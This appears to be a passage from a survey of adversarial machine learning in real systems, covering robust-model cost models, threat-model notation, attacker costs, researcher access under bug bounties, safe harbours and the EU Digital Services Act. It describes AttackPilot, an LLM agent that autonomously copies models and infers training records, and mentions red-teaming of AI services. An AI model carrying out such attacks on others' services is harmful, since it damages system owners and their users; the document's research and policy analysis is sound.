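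A 2020 malware contest supports the claim that simpler attacks deserve attention first. The winning detector combined known malware signatures, machine learning and a layer designed to catch attackers who probed it with repeated queries. It stopped 77% of the malware that contestants submitted. But the winning attackers got all 50 of their samples past every detector by hiding the malware inside other programs. A model trained to resist small changes to a file would not necessarily have stopped them.

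Biggio and Carlini's group want to know whether a model or defence holds up when a capable person tries to break it. Sophos has to decide which attack its staff should work on next. A successful white-box attack shows that one model can be broken, but it is weak evidence for Sophos's decision, because it doesn't show that anyone will use the attack or that the attack will get past the rest of the system.

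### When a robust model is worth the cost

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that most applications have no immediate need for a robust model, meaning one that attackers can't easily fool. Robust training can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training, and the resulting model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

They compare the cost of errors with and without robust training. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost through robust training and p the share of inputs that are attacks. Let an error on an attack cost k times as much as an ordinary error. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model does as well on attacks as on other inputs. The two models then cost the same when

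(1 − p)(1 − A) + kp = (1 − p)(1 − A + z) + kp(1 − A + z),

which gives

z = kpA / (1 − p + kp).

In one example, the ordinary model is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are attacks and all errors cost the same. The robust model is then worthwhile only if it is at least 94.05% accurate, before counting the cost of training it.

The result is very sensitive to k, and Raff and colleagues acknowledge that an attack can cost far more than an ordinary mistake. A borrower approved by mistake may repay some of the loan, but a fraudster may move all the money abroad. The following figures apply their equation to other cases.

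| Share of inputs that are attacks | Cost of an attack relative to an ordinary error | Lowest acceptable accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 94.05% |
| 1% | 10 | 86.3% |
| 1% | 100 | 47.3% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 94.06% |

If 1% of inputs are attacks, and each attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, even a model that is wrong half the time would be worth using. If only 0.01% are attacks, there is almost no reason to use it. A company therefore needs a good estimate of how often attackers try, which few companies have.

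Raff and colleagues fill this gap with their own judgement. They rate white-box evasion as impractical against an average company and evasion with less knowledge as realistic. A rating for the average company can mislead, as the Cylance case shows, because any company that distributes its detector to customers also gives attackers a copy to study. They recommend robust models for some organisations, including governments, banks and suppliers whose models are used in other companies' products. They also expect the need for robust models to grow, because as companies fix easier weaknesses, fooling the model will eventually become the easiest way in.

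### How to describe an attack on an unknown system

Arguments about realism are easier to settle when researchers state exactly what the attacker can do. Apruzzese and colleagues want authors to state what the attacker knows about each component and whether the attacker can read or change it. Someone who can query a system may not be able to read the model, and someone who can add training data may never see an output. Authors should also specify what output the attacker sees.

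One recommendation is to assume that the attacker is an expert in the general subject. A phisher, for example, should be expected to know how web pages work, but not necessarily anything about the detector.

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, offer a compact notation for part of this. They study services that explain their predictions, for instance by showing which parts of an input mattered most, and describe an attack setting as

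T = ⟨G, K_M, O, A_E, K_D, Q⟩.

- G is the attacker's goal and the asset at risk.
- K_M is what the attacker knows about the model.
- O is the prediction output that the attacker sees.
- A_E is how the attacker obtains an explanation, if there is one.
- K_D is any other data or knowledge the attacker has.
- Q is the number of queries, and whether the attacker can choose each one after seeing earlier answers.

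The notation separates K_M from O and A_E because a service can hide its model and still reveal a lot about it. Oksuz and colleagues cite an experiment in which Milli and colleagues copied a hidden network that classifies handwritten digits. Reaching 95% accuracy took ten queries when the service returned gradients and 1,000 when it returned only labels, though many papers would call the attacker "black-box" in both cases.

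For an invisible system, O should also include how long the output takes to appear and what else could have caused it. The notation doesn't include the system's other components or the attacker's working time, so authors have to add them.

### Rewriting a "black-box" claim

Suppose a paper claims, "Our black-box attack evades social-network spam detectors 80% of the time," because the researchers trained a text classifier on public posts and got 160 of 200 advertisements past it. Listing the components of a social network would show how little of it they tested.

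| Component | What the attacker knows | Can read it | Can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Limited: has similar public posts | No | No |
| Preprocessing | Nothing | No | No |
| Text classifier | Limited: knows its task, not its design or weights | No, sees only its score | No |
| Threshold for blocking a post | Everything | Yes | No |
| Account and activity checks | Not in the experiment | n/a | n/a |

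The rest of the threat model might be:

- G: make the classifier accept an advertisement that still advertises the product
- K_M: the classifier's task, but not its architecture or weights
- O: an exact spam score for each draft, returned at once
- A_E: none
- K_D: 20,000 labelled public posts
- Q: up to 500 drafts per advertisement, each chosen after seeing the previous scores, with no penalty for suspicious drafts
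- Working time: three weeks for one person to build the attack, then five minutes per advertisement

A better version of the claim would be: "We trained a text classifier on public posts. After three weeks of preparation, an attacker who could see the spam scores of up to 500 drafts got 160 of 200 advertisements past it. We did not test account checks, rate limits or delayed decisions." This is less impressive, but another researcher could repeat the experiment or compare the attack fairly with a different one.

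On a real social network, several entries would change. O might be the number of people who viewed a post after a day, and Q would depend on how many accounts the attacker could risk losing. On X, A_E might include the pilot tool that shows some users whether the ranking system has affected their posts.

### Counting the attacker's costs

An attack requires more than queries, as the phishing contest showed. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest estimating human effort from the time it takes to write the code, perhaps using the dated changes in a software repository, though they admit this is imperfect. They would then judge how likely the attack is by comparing the attacker's likely gain with the resources the attack requires. Combining that likelihood with the damage gives the risk, which the defender can weigh against the price of a countermeasure.

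The spam example shows why this matters. Let F be the cost of building the attack, P the chance that a post gets through and v the average income from a post that does. If posting itself costs nothing, the spammer breaks even after

n = F / (Pv)

posts. With invented figures of $4,000 for the three weeks' work, an 80% chance of success and one cent per successful post, that is 500,000 posts. An attack that looks subtle in the laboratory then has to run at a volume that Facebook's activity layer exists to catch. At that volume P would probably fall, which would push the break-even point higher still.

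The attacker's gain can also differ from the defender's loss. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of ransomware that gets past a commercial malware detector. If the customer pays the ransom, the attacker gains what the customer loses, but the detector's developer may lose almost nothing because its contract limits its liability. The developer and the customer could therefore disagree about whether a better detector is worth the money.

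Such sums may hardly matter to a government with a large budget. Apruzzese and colleagues want researchers who assume this kind of attacker to say so openly, but note that even governments don't have unlimited resources.

### How AI agents change the cost

AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out a series of steps, could reduce F considerably. In *AttackPilot*, Wu, Wen and colleagues (2025) built an agent that attacks ML services without human help. It tries to copy a model, work out whether a particular record was in the training data, infer a sensitive attribute or reconstruct training images. They tested it on 20 image classification services, five times each.

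The agent, using the language model GPT-4o, completed every run. Each run cost $0.63 on average and took about 17 minutes. The table compares the agent's average accuracy with that of a human expert who used a standard toolkit.

| Attack | Agent | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying training records | 82.2% | 83.2% |
| Copying the model | 52.0% | 49.2% |
| Inferring a sensitive attribute | 72.4% | 74.8% |

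The expert kept the toolkit's default settings instead of adjusting them to each service, which made the comparison more favorable to the agent. But the expert also knew how the researchers had trained the targets, and the agent did not.

The $0.63 cost does not include most of the expertise. Wu and colleagues gave the agent working attack programs, suitable datasets and model architectures, and detailed guidance for each difficult decision. A general-purpose agent with the same programs and data completed only 26.3% of its runs. People had therefore done much of the hard work in advance, but anyone who obtained the agent could reuse that work for very little money.

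The targets were also easy to study. The researchers built all 20 services themselves, and each returned a probability for every possible label. Some also returned the model's internal summary of an image. The researchers tested evasion only briefly, outside the main experiments. The study is therefore good evidence that agents can run known attacks cheaply on services that return this much information, but it shows little about attacks on a working spam filter.

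GPT-4o was an old model by October 2026, and newer ones are much better at programming. Agents are therefore probably cheaper and need less guidance than in this study, though the evidence is their general progress, not measurements of attacks on closed systems. This progress weakens Berlin's 2022 argument, because the engineering he called the expensive part is the kind of work that agents now do well. If an agent cut the spammer's $4,000 to $40, the break-even point would fall from 500,000 posts to 5,000, and a quieter attack could be profitable.

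An agent can't shorten every part of an attack. A spammer still has to keep an account active while waiting for a slow platform's decisions. Agents could run many accounts in parallel, but that would create the coordinated activity that platforms look for. An agent's expertise therefore helps attackers most against closed systems that respond immediately, and much less against invisible ones.

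## How researchers can get more access

AI agents may make experiments on closed systems cheaper, but they can't show a researcher how an invisible system is built. Only the company that runs the system can provide that information, either voluntarily or because a law requires it. Researchers have six main ways to learn more or to test more safely.

| Route | What it reveals about the architecture | Who can use it | Who controls publication |
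|---|---|---|---|
| Published schematic | The main components and their order | Anyone | The company |
| Released component | One part in full | Anyone | The researcher |
| Joint work with the owner | Potentially everything | People the company accepts | Usually the company |
| Bug bounty | Nothing directly | Anyone who accepts the rules | The rules of the programme |
| Legal protection for testing | Nothing directly | Anyone who tests in good faith | The researcher, often after a delay |
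| Legal right to data | Records of what the system did, and perhaps how it changed | Researchers whom a regulator has approved | The researcher, who must publish |

### What companies can offer voluntarily

Apruzzese and colleagues think it is unrealistic to ask companies to release whole systems. They ask instead for high-level schematics like the one of Facebook's four layers, bug bounties with clear rules for researchers, and staff to handle researchers' requests. The staff would help with what they describe as a significant barrier, simply getting in touch with practitioners.

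A company can easily publish a schematic of its system, which would help every researcher. Including rough pass rates for each layer would make the schematic far more useful, but spammers could also use them to find the weakest layer.

Working jointly with a company can reveal much more, but it makes researchers less independent. Nasr and colleagues published their attack on Gmail with the approval of the team responsible. A company could also refuse to approve a paper, and outsiders would not hear about it. Published joint studies therefore probably over-represent flaws that the company has already fixed, as Google had in this case.

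Companies also choose whom they work with. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) report that researchers had a strong impression that knowing somebody at OpenAI made it easier to join the company's access programmes. Some applicants to such programmes never received an answer. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who already did such research, so it leaves out anyone who gave up earlier. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits select the researchers instead, and take responsibility for any misuse. Meta has used the University of Michigan as an intermediary in a similar arrangement for social media data.

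Companies can withdraw access that they offer voluntarily. Boutopoulou (2026) recalls in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that Twitter ended free access to its research API in 2023, and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for studying its platforms, a year later.

### Why bug bounties rarely cover evasion

A bug bounty pays people who report flaws, which gives a company independent testing and gives researchers a defined way to contact it. Most bounties suit ordinary software better than ML. OpenAI, for example, invites reports of "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws". A stolen password database clearly qualifies, but a spam post with a misleading score is a less clear case, because the software ran as its developers wrote it.

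The bounties and legal protections that Longpre and colleagues examined in 2024 mostly covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts. Developers' rules often prohibited attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. A researcher who evaded a filter could therefore break the service's rules without qualifying for a reward.

Companies have a practical reason to exclude evasion from the attacks they reward. A programmer can fix a faulty password check, but nobody knows how to remove every adversarial example from a neural network. A company that paid for every altered file that fooled a model like Magika, Gmail's file-type detector, would have to keep paying indefinitely. It could instead reward only new methods, or run a contest with a fixed prize, like the 2021 phishing contest.

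### Legal protection for testing

Researchers may also want to test a service that has no suitable bounty. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of leading AI services prohibited much of such testing, and they knew of suspended accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. In the United States, a company might also sue researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers.

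They propose that companies make two commitments, which they call a legal and a technical safe harbour.

- **Legal:** the company will not sue researchers who test in good faith and follow its disclosure rules.
- **Technical:** the company will try not to penalise their accounts, and will restore any account it suspends by mistake.

In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could not be the sole judge of whether researchers had acted in good faith, a power Meta and Anthropic had under their policies at the time.

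The protection Longpre and colleagues propose depends on what people did, which a court or reviewer can examine afterwards. A criminal who claimed to be a researcher but sold a flaw or used it against the public would have no protection. It is harder to judge an account that looks malicious while the test is still running. For these cases, they suggest either having a trusted institution approve researchers in advance or giving suspended researchers a transparent appeal.

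If Facebook exempted a researcher's account from suspension, a study of spam detection would measure a weaker system than the real one, because the account would no longer face the same access and activity checks as a spammer's. Letting the researcher appeal a suspension after the test avoids this problem, since the platform can treat the account like any other until the appeal.

The duty not to harm users also makes safe harbours less suitable for invisible systems than for closed systems that reply to the sender. Nasr and colleagues could send malware to their own account, so no stranger received it, but a researcher who wants to know whether a platform hides spam may have to show the spam to real people.

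They also don't reveal the system's architecture. Longpre and colleagues note that when an AI service refuses a request, an outsider often can't tell whether a separate filter caught the input, the model declined to answer or the user interface cut off the response. Permission to send more requests helps only in the way more queries helped with Google Translate.

### What companies have adopted since 2024

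After seeing an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. Longpre and colleagues thought the scope of the new protection was still somewhat unclear.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounty programmes, announced a standard safe harbour for AI testing. An organisation that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action, waive some restrictions in its terms of service and support researchers if someone else sues them. These commitments closely resemble the legal half of the 2024 proposal. The announcement includes no promise about suspended accounts and names no organisation that had adopted the framework.

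The framework covers only systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. If a shop runs its chatbot on another company's model, the shop's permission may not cover the model. In disputes about good faith in ordinary security research, HackerOne tells both sides to refer to common best practice, which is fairer than leaving the decision to the company.

None of these promises can prevent a criminal prosecution. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. CyberScoop describes HackerOne's framework as an attempt to get industry to offer similar protection for research on AI. The department's policy concerns security flaws, so a researcher who makes a model produce illegal images, for example, could still be in legal danger.

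### The right to data under European law

The EU's Digital Services Act places special legal duties on online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. Article 40 requires them to share data with researchers in two ways.

Under paragraph 12, researchers apply to the platform itself for data that is already visible on it, such as public posts. Under paragraph 4, they apply to a national regulator for non-public data. The regulator in the country where the platform is established makes the decision. For most large platforms, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.

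According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, applicants for non-public data must

- belong to a research organisation,
- be independent of commercial interests,
- disclose who funds the work,
- be able to keep the data secure and confidential,
- request only what the project needs,
- study systemic risks in the EU or measures against them,
- publish the results free of charge.

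These conditions exclude many of the people who have taught outsiders the most about hidden systems. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* had six authors, four of whom worked for companies, so that team could not have applied together.

The conditions are strict, but the list of data is generous. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025), which sets out the procedure for non-public data, gives examples that include

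- data on content moderation systems, including logs of changes to them,
- archives of moderated posts and accounts,
- results of tests in which a platform tries out new features on some of its users.

Such records could solve several problems for outside researchers. A log of changes would show whether a platform had altered its detector between two experiments. An archive of moderated accounts would replace the guesswork in studies of shadow banning. Records from each layer of a spam defence might even let researchers calculate conditional pass rates, which they can't get from a stand-in model.

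### How trade secrets and security limit requests

A platform that receives a request can ask the regulator to change it. The European Commission states that commercial considerations should not automatically lead to a refusal, but can justify a different form of access. For example, the regulator may require researchers to analyse the data inside a secure environment without taking a copy away. If the two sides disagree, they can try mediation, but the regulator still makes the decision.

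Security is a harder objection to answer than commercial secrecy when researchers want to study a spam detector. A platform can reasonably argue that leaked thresholds would help spammers. A secure environment makes a leak less likely, but researchers must also publish their results, and a useful paper on why a detector fails may contain the details the platform wants to protect. The regulation's examples don't make clear whether "data on algorithmic or other content moderation systems" includes a model's weights.

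Article 40 gives researchers access to data that a platform holds, but it does not authorise attack experiments, such as sending altered posts to a live service. Curiosity about a detector's weaknesses is also not a sufficient reason to request data. According to Tech Policy Press, researchers can get access only to study systemic risks or their mitigation, and scholars still disagree about what counts as a systemic risk.

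Some research on attacks could still qualify. The spread of illegal content is one of the recognised risks, and a filter that removes advertisements for counterfeit sunglasses is a measure against it. A researcher could plausibly request records of such advertisements to find out which ones got through and what their sellers had changed. Like the study based on the phishing detector's logs, this would examine real attackers, but it could also include posts that the filter had passed with high confidence.

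### What the first requests have produced

National regulators began assessing applications for non-public data on 29 October 2025, according to the Belgian media regulator Medienrat (2025). They have 80 working days to decide whether to send a request to the platform, and they can extend this deadline. An application submitted on the first day would have reached the 80-day limit around the end of February 2026.

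*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that regulators had not approved any researchers' applications for access by mid-September 2026. Regulators were questioning applicants over several rounds, and a study of several platforms needed a separate application for each. The account is second-hand, from Bruns's notes on a conference talk by Katrin Weller, but her institute, GESIS in Germany, advises researchers on these requests.

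Applicants also have to work out what to ask for. Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller called the existing ones superficial. Researchers can request data that a catalogue omits, but they first have to guess that it exists.

Researchers have had more success with public data, mostly through conflict with X. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that the Commission had found that X accepted only 4.7% of requests. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give one organisation access for research on the Hungarian elections.

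X then offered free access through its API, faster decisions on applications, and terms that let eligible researchers collect public data automatically. The Commission accepted the offer in July. In *X's Data Access Remedies*, Samuel (2026) doubts that the changes will last and points out that researchers can test them only by applying for access. If X does what it offered, a study like the 2020 check of 2.5 million Twitter profiles should become easier to repeat.

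Public data is much less useful for studying what a filter removes. Stravato Emes (2026) reports in *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* that research APIs left out about half of what users saw on Instagram's Explore feed and a quarter of the videos on TikTok's For You feed. Meta and TikTok also require researchers to delete content that the platforms later remove, which is the most relevant content for a study of moderation.

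The same law requires large platforms to publish yearly risk assessments and independent audits, which anyone can read without applying. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes these documents as long, legalistic and hard to understand. Tech Policy Press has built a searchable library of them. Stravato Emes cites an analysis of TikTok's audit that found even the auditors could not verify whether the company had modified its systems during the period they were assessing.

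### Whether releasing a component is worth the risk

A company can avoid these delays by publishing part of a system, but then attackers get it too. In a brief discussion of this trade-off, Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that Magika's release made their attack on Gmail easier, but argue that a release also lets security researchers study a real system and develop better defences.

Their own study is weak evidence for that benefit, because Google's staff could have studied Magika without a public release. The code that X published is a better example, because an unaffiliated blogger found in it a way for X to demote an account without showing its owner a label.

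Nasr and colleagues also argue that a company can release a model safely if it uses a sufficiently different one itself. They conclude that if the company's own model depends on a secret key, as Gmail's does, having the public version gives an attacker no advantage. Their results make this plausible for attackers who work only from copies. But the protection also makes outside research harder, because Gmail's model no longer matches the public one. An outsider who finds a flaw in Magika today can't assume that Gmail has it too.

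The researchers reduced this drawback by releasing the code for the defence, so others can train a version with their own key and look for weaknesses in the design. They withheld the code for the attack because criminals might use it, but offered it to universities on request. Withholding it probably delays a skilled attacker only a little, since the attack adapts a published method.

Withholding code also makes a study harder to check. Apruzzese and colleagues found that only half of the 88 papers they reviewed came with source code, and they suspect that some researchers withhold it because they fear criticism. They want the field to treat mistakes as something to learn from. Other researchers spotted some errors in the evaluation of an earlier study, DeepSec, because its code was public.

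Whether a release helps defenders more than attackers depends partly on how long the component will stay in use. Suppose that attackers find a particular flaw at an average rate of a per year and researchers at a rate of b, and that the company fixes it as soon as a researcher reports it. If both rates are constant, the chance that attackers find the flaw first, within t years, is

P(t) = a / (a + b) × (1 − e^(−(a + b)t)).

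The table uses invented rates. Releasing the component doubles the attackers' rate and multiplies the researchers' rate by five, because outsiders could hardly study it before.

| | Kept closed | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' rate, a | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Researchers' rate, b | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Attackers find it first within 1 year | 17% | 26% |
| Attackers find it first within 10 years | 63% | 44% |

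With these figures, the release increases the risk at first and reduces it only if the component stays in use for more than about three years. A file-type detector that many products share for a decade would therefore be a better candidate than a spam model that a platform replaces every few months. Slow repairs, like those that Microsoft's researchers described, make a release less attractive. A company can make a release more likely to reduce the risk by letting outside researchers examine the component for some months before it publishes the code.
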